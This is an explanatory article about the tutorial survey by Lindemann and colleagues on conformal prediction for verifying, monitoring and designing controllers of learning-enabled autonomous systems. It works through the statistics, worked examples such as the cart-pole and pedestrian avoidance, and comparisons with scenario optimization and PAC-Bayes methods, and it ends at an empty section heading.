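# Lars Lindemann's tutorial on formal verification and control with conformal prediction

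## The tutorial, its aim and the statistical guarantee it rests on

In formal verification, computer scientists and control engineers try to prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, for example that a car stays in its lane or that a drone never drops below a set height. Such proofs need a tractable model of the system. Neural networks now do much of the perception, prediction and steering in autonomous machines, and they are rarely tractable. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a tutorial survey by Lars Lindemann, Yiqi Zhao, Xinyi Yu, George Pappas and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, collects methods that give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof covering every case. An engineer runs the system (or one part of it) a number of times, records its errors, and uses a statistical tool called conformal prediction to compute a limit that the next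 error will stay under with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

### Authors, versions and lectures

Lindemann and colleagues write for people who know robots or control systems but not conformal prediction. An early version lists four of the five authors at the University of Southern California and the fifth, Pappas, at the University of Pennsylvania. Lindemann has since moved to ETH Zurich. They posted the first version on 31 August 2024 and revised it on 11 April and 15 August 2025. The journal version appeared in 2025 in *IEEE Control Systems*, volume 45, number 6, pages 72 to 122. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) and *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) both give this reference. Between versions, the summary changed from saying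 that the authors "design" algorithms to saying that they present "recent advances". The later wording is more accurate, since most of the algorithms come from papers published between 2022 and 2024.

Lindemann presented the control half of the material at UC San Diego on 11 October 2024, in a talk titled *Safe Control for Learning-Enabled Autonomy with Conformal Prediction*. Lindemann, Deshmukh and Zhao organized a half-day course based largely on the survey, the *CPS-IoT Tutorial on Practical Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems* (2025), held in Irvine on 6 May 2025, and put the slides and code online. Lindemann also has a talk in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly online series on ways to give AI numerical safety guarantees. The abstract of that talk, *Verifiable AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems with Conformal Prediction*, lists the tutorial as the talk's paper. According to the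 abstract, the talk is mainly about predicting failures while a system is running and presents two algorithms for this, one accurate and one interpretable. It also covers distribution shift and the design of safe controllers.

### Why the authors give up exact proof

A typical requirement for a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands is that if the brightness of a given image changes slightly, the steering angle moves by less than two degrees. Deciding exactly whether a network meets such a requirement is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of every known exact algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the network. In the common ReLU network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and an exact method may have to check a great many of them. The usual exact methods translate the question into a mixed-integer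 program or a satisfiability problem, and they become too slow on large networks.

Faster methods replace the true set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set meets the requirement, so does the network. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the requirement. Verification researchers call such methods sound but conservative. Computation time and conservatism both get worse when the network operates in a loop with a vehicle, its sensors and other traffic. Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in lecture slides that share the survey's title, start by observing that these learning-enabled systems are fragile, which makes the lack of a usable way to check them a problem.

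The tutorial replaces a guarantee for every input with a weaker one, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for an input drawn at random from some distribution. The engineer chooses the failure probability δ. A network that fails on one input in ten thousand can pass at δ = 0.001, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that an adversary picks on purpose. But the weaker guarantee lets the engineer treat the network as a black box.

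The word "practical" in the subtitle has a definite meaning, which the organizers of the Irvine course spell out. The algorithms should scale to complex systems, come with formal correctness guarantees, and be easy enough for a novice to understand and extend. Lindemann and colleagues pursue four goals with them:

- verify a single learned component, such as a network that estimates position from images;
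- design a controller that stays safe despite the errors of the components it relies on;
- verify a whole system before use, from a batch of complete runs;
- monitor a system during use, and predict from the run so far whether it will break its specification.

The specifications range from reaching a place without colliding to requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always stay above 100 feet". All four goals use the same small piece of statistics.

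### How conformal prediction works

The method needs one number per case, called the nonconformity score, that measures how badly things went. It might be the distance between where a network places a pedestrian and where the pedestrian actually is.

1. Choose δ and the score.
2. Collect K cases that played no part in training the network (the calibration data), and compute the score of each.
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
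4. Take the score at rank p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call it C. If p is larger than K, set C to infinity.

The theorem states that the score R of a new case satisfies R ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with K = 100 and δ = 0.05, (K+1)(1−δ) is 95.95, so C is the 96th smallest of the 100 scores.

The proof uses only the ranks of the new score R and the K calibration scores when all K + 1 are sorted together. Ignoring ties, R ≤ C exactly when at most p − 1 calibration scores are below R, which puts R among the p smallest of the K + 1 scores. If all the scores are independent draws from one distribution, R is equally likely to have any of the K + 1 ranks, so the probability that R ≤ C is p/(K+1). Since p is (K+1)(1−δ) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − δ. Ties can only raise it. In the example, it is 96/101, or 0.9505. Without the "+1", p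 would be 95, the more obvious choice for 100 scores, and the probability would be 95/101, about 0.941, which is below the target.

The argument does not use the shape of the distribution or the inner workings of the network, which is what Lindemann and colleagues mean when they call the method free of assumptions about either. It does rely on symmetry between old and new cases. The scores need not be independent, but they must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Moving a robot from the laboratory to a rainy street can easily break that condition, a problem known as distribution shift. The argument also requires the cutoff rank p to be fixed in advance. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) contains a variant that gives the calibration scores weights computed from the data. The rank calculation then no longer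 gives the coverage directly, so a different proof is needed.

A finite limit requires a minimum amount of data. C is finite only if p ≤ K, and because K is a whole number this is the same as (K+1)(1−δ) ≤ K. Multiply out and rearrange, and the condition becomes (K+1)δ ≥ 1, or

K ≥ (1−δ)/δ.

The minimum number of calibration cases is 19 for δ = 0.05, 999 for δ = 0.001, and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million. Nineteen drives around a test track are practical, but a million would require a simulator, and then the gap between simulator and road becomes the problem. At the minimum, p equals K and C is the worst score in the calibration data, so a single freak run can determine the limit for every new case.

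This version of the method, with separate data for training and calibration, is called split conformal prediction. An older variant, full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration data, but it has to retrain the predictor for every candidate output value, so the tutorial does not use it.

The theorem holds for any score, but a poorly chosen one gives a limit too large to be useful. The authors admit that they know no general rule for choosing a score, and much of the ingenuity in the later algorithms goes into that choice.

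### What the probability is taken over

The theorem gives a marginal guarantee, meaning that its probability covers the draw of the calibration data and the draw of the new case together. If many engineers each collected K fresh calibration cases, computed their own C, and tested it on one new case, then on average the new score would stay within C for at least a share 1 − δ of them.

An engineer with a single calibration set, however, has a fixed C, so the chance that a new score is at most C, her actual coverage, is fixed too. It may be above or below 1 − δ, depending on which calibration set she drew. If F(c) denotes the probability that a score is at most c, her actual coverage is F(C). When the scores have a continuous distribution, applying F to them gives uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so F(C) behaves like the p-th smallest of K uniform numbers. It therefore follows a beta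 distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. Its mean is p/(K+1), the same figure as in the rank argument, because marginal coverage is the average of actual coverage over calibration sets. For δ = 0.05, the spread around the mean is as follows.

| Calibration cases K | Rank p | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 0.950 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.950 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 476 | 0.950 | 0.010 |
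| 1,000 | 951 | 0.950 | 0.007 |

With the bare minimum of 19 cases, the chance that the actual coverage falls below 90% is 0.9 to the power 19, about 13.5%, even though the theorem still holds. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) illustrates the same effect on synthetic data, where the marginal figure is a fair guide to the coverage a user will get with 1,000 calibration points but not with 100. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) uses this effect to object to the way people advertise the method. Users calibrate only once, so an average over imaginary recalibrations is not what they need to know. The same objection applies to robots. If a manufacturer calibrates once and ships a thousand machines, a calibration set that happens to give low coverage affects all of them.

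The share of new trajectories that stay within a limit can also exceed the target by chance. Vogel and colleagues computed a 90% limit for the error of a simulated inverted pendulum, and 92.3% of newly drawn error trajectories stayed within it.

The remedy is a calibration-conditional guarantee. The engineer chooses a second small probability β and asks for a limit such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration draw, the actual coverage is at least 1 − δ. No method can promise this for every possible calibration set without further assumptions, but β can be very small. The algorithm hardly changes: she sorts the scores as before and takes a higher rank. In the simplest version, which goes back to Vladimir Vovk, one of the founders of conformal prediction, she replaces the level 1 − δ in the rank formula with

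1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the success rate in K independent trials can differ from the true rate. A second version instead adds √(2δ ln(1/β)/K) + 2 ln(1/β)/K, which works better when δ is small. With K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the marginal method uses the 951st smallest score, the second version the 982nd, and the Hoeffding version the 999th. Using the beta distribution directly lowers the rank to about the 966th. For these values of δ and β, the Hoeffding version needs about 960 cases to give a finite limit, compared with 19 for the marginal guarantee.

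Lindemann and colleagues state their results with marginal guarantees throughout and point out that a reader can convert any of the algorithms by changing the rank in this way. Marginal guarantees are a reasonable choice for teaching, but the choice matters when comparing their numbers with those of rival techniques. Scenario optimization (which solves a design problem on sampled cases and then bounds the risk of the solution) and PAC-Bayes theory (which bounds the error of randomized predictors) both give guarantees of the calibration-conditional kind.

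Neither kind of guarantee applies to a particular situation. If about one case in seven is in fog, a limit that holds in 95% of all cases might hold in 99% of those in daylight and 70% of those in fog. Guaranteed coverage for each kind of input would be far more useful, but no method can provide it from finite calibration data for a general distribution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) notes this and offers probabilistic lower bounds on that coverage instead. Eom and Ersal encountered the problem in simulations of a vehicle avoiding a moving obstacle. Their controller kept the average risk below its limit, but when they evaluated the risk separately for each of 1,000 obstacle trajectories, it exceeded the limit on 6.0% of them. They attributed this to the guarantee being marginal. None of the violations led to a collision, and a baseline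 without conformal prediction exceeded the limit on 52.9% of trajectories.

A partial remedy is to train a second model to estimate how large the error tends to be for a given input, and to divide each error by that estimate before sorting. The resulting limit is wider for inputs with larger estimated errors. It reflects how hard an input is to predict only as well as the second model does, and the guarantee remains marginal.

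### A robot with noisy sensors

In the tutorial's first worked example, a robot moves in the plane and has to visit two places whose exact locations it does not know. It must be within 0.6 of the first at time 5 and within 0.6 of the second at time 15. The probability that it meets both requirements must be at least 0.95. It must also finish within 0.2 of the point (5, 5) at time 20. The robot has only one noisy sensor reading for each place. The places vary at random within two small rectangles and the sensor noise follows a Laplace distribution, but the designer knows neither fact and has only K past readings paired with the true locations.

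Lindemann and colleagues use the larger of the two sensor errors as the score. A 95% limit on the larger error covers both sensors at once, whereas a separate 95% limit for each would leave up to a 10% chance that at least one fails. They compute C from the calibration data and then plan a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each sensor reading, which requires no probability theory. If the reading is off by no more than C, the robot passes within 0.6 of the true location, by the triangle inequality.

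To check the marginal guarantee for the sensors, they draw K calibration cases and one test case, see whether the test score stays under C, and repeat. Over 500 repetitions they report coverage of 0.963 for K = 100, 0.947 for K = 500 and 0.957 for K = 1,000. The middle figure lies below 0.95 and the sequence shows no trend, but neither is cause for alarm. The theory gives almost exactly 0.95 in all three cases, and the standard error of a share over 500 trials is about 0.01. (A share over exactly 500 single trials can only be a multiple of 0.002, which none of the three figures is, so the number of trials in print is probably not quite the number they ran.)

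The tutorial uses a different experiment to check the spread of actual coverage. It holds each of 500 calibration sets fixed, tests that set's C on 500 new cases, and records the share that stays under C. A histogram of these shares should approach the beta distribution as the number of test cases and calibration sets grows. A second histogram shows the task's success rate for each calibration set, which is how often the robot comes within 0.6 of both true locations. For any given set, this rate can't be lower than the sensor coverage and may well be higher, because when a reading is off by more than C, the error is sometimes in a harmless direction and the robot still gets close enough.

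## Checking a finished system before and during use

An engineer often has to check whether a finished controller, perhaps a neural network that someone else trained by trial and error, meets its specification. If she can run it many times, on a test track or in a simulator, and reduce each run to a single number, she can apply conformal prediction to those numbers. Signal temporal logic provides a way to calculate the number for each run.

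### From a specification to a performance function

The recipe starts with conditions on a single moment. Each has a function that is at least zero when the condition holds and that measures the margin. For "stay above 100 feet", the function is the altitude minus 100. The engineer then combines the margins in the same way as the specification combines the conditions:

- "not" changes the sign;
- "and" takes the minimum, and "or" the maximum;
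- "always" takes the minimum over the time interval, and "eventually" the maximum;
- "A until B" takes, for each moment in the interval, the smaller of B's margin at that moment and A's lowest margin up to then, and keeps the largest of these values.

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it doesn't need a separate rule. Applying the rules gives the performance function, and if its value is positive, the run meets the specification. All time intervals must be bounded so that a run of finite length is enough to determine whether the specification is met.

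In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a simulated F-16 fighter must stay at or above 100 feet for 150 time steps, and its speed must not exceed 650 feet per second whenever it is below 300 feet. At a step where it flies at 250 feet and 640 feet per second, the first condition has a margin of 150. The second condition holds if the aircraft is either at 300 feet or higher (margin −50) or slow enough (margin 10), so it takes the larger margin, 10. Both conditions must hold, so the value for the step is the smaller of 150 and 10. The performance of the whole run is the lowest such value over all steps. The first margin is in feet and the second is in feet per second, but the minimum ignores units, so the choice of units affects which condition determines the result.

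### Certifying a controller from complete runs

To check a controller, the engineer uses the negative of the performance function as the nonconformity score, so that bad runs have high scores. Conformal prediction then gives a limit C such that a new run's performance is at least −C with probability at least 1 − δ. Lindemann and colleagues count the check as passed if C is below zero, because the guaranteed performance is then positive. Otherwise, the check is inconclusive. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method uses only one number per run.

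The tutorial's test case is the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart underneath it. At each step, a neural network receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, then pushes the cart left or right. Every simulated run starts from a random state close to rest. For 228 steps, the pole must stay within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright and the cart within 4.5 units of the origin. A run's performance is its smallest margin at any step, where the two margins are 0.2 minus the size of the angle and 4.5 minus the cart's distance from the origin.

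With δ = 0.05, Lindemann and colleagues computed C from 100, 300 and 500 runs, and repeated each experiment 500 times. The average C was about −0.113 each time, and a new run stayed within the limit in 95.0%, 95.6% and 95.2% of the repetitions. A C of −0.113 limits the angle to about 0.087 radians, or 5 degrees, which is less than half of what the specification allows. It limits the cart's position only loosely, to 4.39 units from the origin. The margin for the angle can never exceed 0.2, so the position does not affect the score until the cart is more than 4.3 units from the origin.

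The same method, without the time operators, works for a single network. In another of the tutorial's examples, a network predicts where a wheeled robot will be ten steps after the start, and the method is used to check whether the predictions fall inside a circle of radius 3. The score is the squared distance from the centre minus 9. The average C was −0.51 with 100 calibration cases and −0.81 with 1,000. The authors conclude that the network reasonably captures where the robot can go. This conclusion is too strong, because the score never compares a prediction with the robot's true position. A network that always predicted the centre of the circle would have a C of −9.

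The tutorial also makes a slip in scoring runs that must stay inside a given set at all times. The August 2025 preprint defines the score as the minimum over time of the signed distance to the set, which is negative inside and positive outside. This minimum is negative if the run is inside the set at even one step, so a car that starts in its lane and then leaves it for good would pass. A minimum is correct for the performance function, which is positive for good runs, but the score reverses the sign and so has to be the maximum over time. The cart-pole test uses the performance function, so the slip does not affect it.

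### What a certificate means

Lindemann and colleagues conclude from the cart-pole test that the system satisfies its specification "with a confidence no less than" 1 − δ. This guarantee is marginal, so it doesn't imply that this particular controller fails in at most 5% of runs, although most readers would take it that way.

Suppose a controller fails in 10% of its runs, and an engineer tests it with δ = 0.05 and 19 calibration runs, the minimum for that δ. C, the worst of the 19 scores, is negative exactly when all 19 runs pass, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. So the engineer would certify the controller about one time in seven, even though it fails twice as often as δ appears to allow.

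This is consistent with the theorem. According to a footnote to the version for single networks, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, *if* C is negative, the new case meets the specification. This if-then statement is false only when the engineer issues a certificate and the next run fails. The probability of both is 0.135 × 0.1, or 0.0135, far below 0.05. For a controller with failure rate q, it is q(1−q)¹⁹, which never exceeds 0.019. The guarantee therefore limits how often a certificate and a failure occur together, but not how often certified controllers fail. If a workshop produced only controllers that fail half the time, hardly any would pass the test, but those few would still fail half the time.

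A calibration-conditional guarantee fixes this problem. Suppose the engineer wants 99% confidence (β = 0.01) that the failure rate is at most 5%, and accepts the controller only if every run passes. A controller with a higher failure rate passes all K runs with probability below 0.95ᴷ, which first drops below 0.01 at K = 90, so 90 runs are enough. The general-purpose formulas from the previous section require many more.

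| Guarantee | Runs for δ = 0.05 | Runs for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 19 | 999 |
| 99% confidence, exact binomial | 90 | 4,603 |
| 99% confidence, formula for small δ | 511 | about 25,600 |
| 99% confidence, Hoeffding formula | 961 | about 2.3 million |

The exact count grows in proportion to 1/δ and the Hoeffding count in proportion to 1/δ², because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that the number of failures varies little when failures are rare. The exact count needs no further assumptions, so there is little reason to use anything else for a pass-or-fail certificate. If an engineer decides in advance to allow one failed run, the exact count rises from 90 runs to 130.

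### Predicting a failure during a run

A controller that meets its specification in 99.9% of runs still fails in 0.1%, and an operator would like to know early if the current run will fail. Conventional monitors give a verdict only when every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the specification or every one would violate it. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), Lindemann, Qin and colleagues instead use a trained network to predict the rest of the run from the part observed so far, and conformal prediction to allow for the network's errors. (STL stands for signal temporal logic.) They propose two monitors, which the tutorial calls "accurate" and "interpretable".

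The accurate monitor joins the observed part of the run to the predicted part and computes the performance of the whole. The true ending of each calibration run is known, so the score can be the predicted performance minus the true performance, which is large when the prediction was too optimistic. If C is 30 and the predicted performance of a new run is 80, the monitor reports a lower limit of 50.

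For the interpretable monitor, the engineer first puts a region around each predicted state, so that all the true future states lie in their regions with probability at least 1 − δ (the next section explains how). For each condition and each future step, the monitor finds the lowest margin anywhere in the region. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the monitor can instead subtract L times the region's radius from the margin at the predicted state. It then combines these worst cases by the usual rules of minimum and maximum. The engineer has to rewrite the specification without "not" beforehand, because negation turns a lower limit on a margin into an upper limit. The monitor produces a lower limit on performance and a record of which condition is at risk and when, which a planner could use to change course. The limit is cautious because the worst cases of all the conditions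 at all the steps need not occur together.

In the 2022 version, the interpretable monitor also needed far more data because Lindemann, Qin and colleagues divided δ by the number of predicted steps. With δ = 0.05 and 200 steps, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.00025, and a finite limit requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had 5,680 for an F-16 simulator. For a self-driving car in the CARLA driving simulator, which runs in real time, they had only 200 per controller and tested just the accurate monitor. The accurate monitor's limit held in 96 of 100 test flights and, for each of two lane-keeping controllers, in 95 of 100 drives. The tutorial avoids dividing δ by using a single score for all the steps.

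The tutorial compares both monitors on the F-16 specification described above, with a check at step 80 of 150, δ = 0.05 and 700 calibration runs. The aircraft starts at about 1,000 feet and 650 feet per second, with small random variations. Lindemann and colleagues report that the interpretable monitor's limit held well over 95% of the time and was clearly looser. The accurate monitor's limit was tight but held in only 93.4% of 500 repetitions.

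That shortfall is consistent with sampling error. With 700 runs the theory predicts coverage of 0.950, so the result is about 1.6 standard errors too low. A figure of 0.934 or less would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The tutorial contains ten such coverage figures, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one came out this low would be about one half. The tutorial also reports tests of each of the 500 limits on 200 further runs, and the resulting shares centre on 0.95, as they should.

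The marginal guarantee has the same weakness for a monitor as for a certificate. With probability at most δ, the monitor clears a run that then fails. If it clears a share s of all runs, the failure rate among the cleared runs can be as high as δ/s. For δ = 0.05, this is 5.6% when the monitor clears nine runs in ten, but 50% when it clears only one in ten. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues word their theorem as if every cleared run passes with probability at least 1 − δ, but they explain in a footnote that they mean unconditional probabilities. Their tests went better than the worst case, as the monitor wrongly cleared one of the 100 drives with one controller and none with the other. The guarantee also covers only a single check, made at a time chosen beforehand. A monitor that repeats the check at every step has more chances to be wrong, and would need a score that covers all the checks.

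### How other statistical methods compare

Engineers used statistical model checking, which checks temporal-logic specifications on sampled runs, long before they took up conformal prediction. In the classical form, the engineer picks two pass rates, one acceptable and one not, and calculates how many runs are needed to tell them apart with small probabilities of error. A sequential version stops as soon as the evidence is clear. Other versions use the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact binomial confidence limit on the pass rate. Lindemann and colleagues argue that these techniques show only whether runs pass, while conformal prediction also shows by what margin.

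They add that conformal prediction can also bound the pass rate. The engineer gives each passing run a score of −1 and each failing run 0, then searches for the smallest δ at which C is still −1. With k passes in K runs, this gives a pass rate of k/(K+1). But she has then chosen δ after seeing the data, and the theorem requires her to fix it in advance. On average, k/(K+1) is slightly below the true pass rate, but in a large batch it is too high nearly half the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound is better for simple pass-or-fail questions, and with no failures it gives exactly the 90 runs in the table.

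In scenario optimization, the engineer chooses the best design that satisfies a constraint in every sampled case, possibly after discarding some of the cases, and then bounds the probability that the design violates the constraint in a new case. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that conformal prediction is a special case. The design is the single number C, the aim is to make it as small as possible, and the constraint is that no score exceeds it, apart from the largest few, which the engineer discards. For d design variables, K samples and r discarded samples, the expected probability of violation is at most

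(r + d)/(K + 1).

Conformal prediction has d = 1 and discards the K − p scores above rank p, so the formula gives the average failure rate from the rank argument, 1 − p/(K+1). O'Sullivan and colleagues also recover the calibration-conditional guarantee, from a binomial formula that reduces to 0.95ᴷ for the certificate above. The formula for expected violation also shows how many more samples are needed to optimize a design on the same data. Keeping the expected violation at 5% without discarding any samples takes 19 samples for one variable and 199 for ten.

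Lindemann and colleagues give this growth with the number of variables as one argument against scenario optimization. Another is that its theory mainly covers convex problems. As an alternative, they describe optimizing on one set of samples and computing C on a second. Early evidence suggests that this needs less data, but the engineer learns the violation probability only afterwards, and Lindemann and colleagues call for more detailed comparisons.

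Later work has brought the two methods closer. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) contains the same one-variable formulation and relates scenario guarantees to the "probably approximately correct" bounds of learning theory, which also combine a confidence level with an error rate. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that calibration-conditional conformal prediction and scenario optimization with discarding, at matching settings, produce identical estimates of the states a system can reach. The paper still distinguishes a forecast about the next observation from a statement about the error of an object already learned. An engineer who only needs one threshold gets the same number either way, and the choice between a marginal and a conditional guarantee matters more. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026),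 a different paper from the one by O'Sullivan and colleagues, uses the word "certificate" only for conditional guarantees.

PAC-Bayes theory limits the error of a randomized predictor or controller, and the limit depends on a distribution that the engineer fixes before seeing the data. She can then train the system to make that limit as small as possible, which has led to controllers with guarantees for new environments. Lindemann and his coauthors do not claim that conformal prediction replaces PAC-Bayes theory, which has a different purpose. They prefer conformal prediction for checking because it is simple, fast and does not depend on how the system works.

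A check that treats the whole system as unknown makes no use of what the engineer does know about it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction only to the errors of the perception network, then uses the known equations of motion and controller to calculate a set that contains the system's state at each step with the chosen probability. If the error limits are loose, the looseness accumulates from step to step. Perception errors often depend on the state, for example when a camera image blurs at high speed, so the method divides the possible states into regions and computes a separate limit for each. On a simulated car climbing a hill using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the resulting sets were much smaller than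 with limits that vary only over time. The method needs a correct model of the motion, whereas the cart-pole check needs only runs of the system.

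## Designing a controller around prediction errors

The checks in the previous section start from a finished controller. An engineer who is still designing one can instead apply conformal prediction to a part of it, such as the network that forecasts how other people will move. Suppose a robot has to cross a square among pedestrians. A trained predictor forecasts their paths, calibration gives a radius around each forecast position, and the robot plans a route that stays outside every circle. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, worked out this approach, and the control half of the tutorial builds on it. It rests on several assumptions:

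- The engineer knows exactly how the robot responds to its controls.
- The task ends after a fixed number of steps, T.
- The robot observes its own position and those of the pedestrians without error.
- For calibration, the engineer has K independent recordings of pedestrian movement, from the same distribution as the scene the robot will meet.
- The pedestrians do not react to the robot (the next section drops this assumption).

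The pedestrians may react to one another, and their paths may follow any distribution. The robot is safe when a function c of its position x and the pedestrian's position e is at least zero. For example, if the robot must keep half a metre away, c is the distance between them minus 0.5. The engineer wants c to be at least zero at all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Covering every step at once

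At the start, the predictor forecasts a position for each of the T steps. The engineer needs a radius for the circle around each forecast such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pedestrian is inside the corresponding circle at every step. The tutorial calls such a set of regions a statistical abstraction. The planner can use it without any further information about the network or the distribution of the paths.

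The simpler way to get the radii is to calibrate each step separately with failure probability δ/T. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of the T bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, which is δ. Like the 2022 version of the interpretable monitor, this method needs a lot of data. It takes at least T/δ − 1 recordings, which is 399 for T = 20 and δ = 0.05.

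The other way is to calibrate one number per recording, the largest error at any step. Forecasts get worse with time, so the largest error would usually come from the last steps, and the early steps would get circles as large as the late ones. The engineer therefore multiplies the error at each step by a constant before taking the maximum. Calibration at level 1 − δ gives a single limit C, and the radius for each step is C divided by that step's constant. A simple choice of constant is one over the largest error at that step in an extra set of recordings. If those largest errors are 0.1 metres at step 1 and 1 metre at step 20, and C is 0.9, the radii are 0.09 and 0.9 metres. Alternatively, the engineer can solve an optimization program for the constants that minimize the limit on the extra recordings, with the sum of the constants fixed.

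Lindemann, Deshmukh and their coauthors compared these methods on pedestrians from ORCA, a simulator in which people steer around each other. The forecasts covered 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The team used 50 recordings to set the constants and 596 for calibration, and repeated the experiment 500 times with 500 test paths each time.

| Method | Rank of the score used, out of 596 | Average coverage (target 0.95) | Time to compute the constants |
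|---|---|---|---|
| δ/T at each step | 596 | 0.994 | none needed |
| Single score, simple constants | 568 | 0.946 | 0.00016 s |
| Single score, optimized constants | 568 | 0.946 | 0.083 s |

The single score gave smaller regions, and the optimized constants gave the smallest. Optimizing the constants took about 500 times as long as using the simple formula. That was still only a twelfth of a second, but the time may rise drastically with more steps or more recordings.

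The first method is so cautious because, at this sample size, its bound at each step is the largest error in the calibration set for that step. A new path exceeds the largest of 596 errors at a given step with probability 1/597, so over 20 steps it breaks 20/597, or about 0.034, bounds on average. Only 0.6% of paths broke any bound, so those paths broke between five and six each on average. A pedestrian who departs from the forecast usually stays away from it for several steps, and Boole's inequality counts each step as a separate failure.

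By the rank argument, coverage for the single score should be 568/597, or 0.951. The average of 0.946 over 500 repetitions is much further from this than it should be if the repetitions were independent, so they may have shared data, such as a common set of test paths. The August 2025 preprint also misprints the formulas for the single score, using the reduced probability δ/T where the proof uses δ, which would mislead anyone implementing the method. The coverage figures fit δ, since δ/T would have given about 0.998.

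With several pedestrians, the engineer takes the maximum over people as well as steps. If a pedestrian may turn left or right, a circle around one forecast has to be large enough to include both possibilities. One remedy is to use a predictor that produces several possible paths. The score is then the distance from the true position to the nearest predicted position, and the region consists of several smaller circles.

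### Keeping the plan outside the regions

The planner knows the forecast position ê but not the true position e. It therefore imposes the constraint

c(x, ê) ≥ L·C,

where C is now the radius for the step in question and L, as for the interpretable monitor, is the most that c can change per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant). When the true position is within C of the forecast, c(x, e) is at least c(x, ê) − L·C, which the constraint keeps at or above zero. For the half-metre rule, L is 1, so the robot stays at least 0.5 + C from the forecast position.

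The planner then solves an ordinary optimization problem, minimizing a quantity such as energy use subject to the robot's equations of motion and this constraint. The planner could instead require c to be at least zero at the worst point of each region. That is never more restrictive, but it puts one optimization problem inside another. For a distance rule and circular regions, both versions allow the same routes.

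### Planning once and replanning

If the robot plans its whole route at the start and follows it without updating it, it needs a radius for every step from 1 to T, computed for forecasts made at time 0. Whenever such a plan exists, the run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But the circles for later steps can be so large that the robot takes a long detour or finds no route.

Model predictive control avoids much of this by planning again at every step. The robot observes the pedestrians, makes new forecasts, plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first step of the plan. Its position at time t + 1 therefore depends only on the plan it made at time t, which kept that position a safe distance from the pedestrians' positions forecast one step earlier. For the run to be safe, the errors of the one-step-ahead forecasts made at times 0 to T − 1 must all be within their radii. The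 engineer still has to cover these T errors jointly, by either of the methods above, but they are all short-range. The radii for later steps affect how well the robot anticipates trouble but not the guarantee, so the planner may replace them with the smaller one-step radii that will apply when those steps arrive.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues compared the two controllers on a robot that moves like a bicycle, controlled through its steering angle and acceleration. They generated 4,500 recordings of three pedestrians in ORCA and used 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The robot had 20 steps to come within 0.25 of a goal, and its cost was the sum of its squared speeds. They set δ to 0.05 and used the δ/T method. In 498 of the 500 test recordings, the pedestrians stayed inside all the regions forecast at the start, again well above the 95% target. The average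 cost was 414 for planning once and 367.1 for replanning, a reduction of 11%. They did not report how many collisions occurred. The assumption that pedestrians do not react to the robot was certain to hold, because the pedestrians were recorded beforehand.

In the second, harder study, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. It planned twice a second for 30 seconds, looking five seconds ahead each time. The study used 1,000 recordings for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Planning only once was impossible because no route satisfied the constraints for all 60 steps. The replanning controller broke the safety constraint in one of the 100 test runs, and 99.985% of the one-step forecasts had errors within their radii, against a required 99.83%.

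The paper presents this as confirmation of its theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiment because of three changes. The paper divides δ by 30 instead of 60, citing a shortage of data, although 1,500 recordings are enough for finite radii at all 60 steps (the minimum is 1,199). For each number of steps ahead, it uses the smallest radius found at any time in the run. It also lets the planner violate the safety constraint for a penalty, since the bicycle equations did not quite match the simulated car and the planner might otherwise have found no solution.

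### When no plan exists

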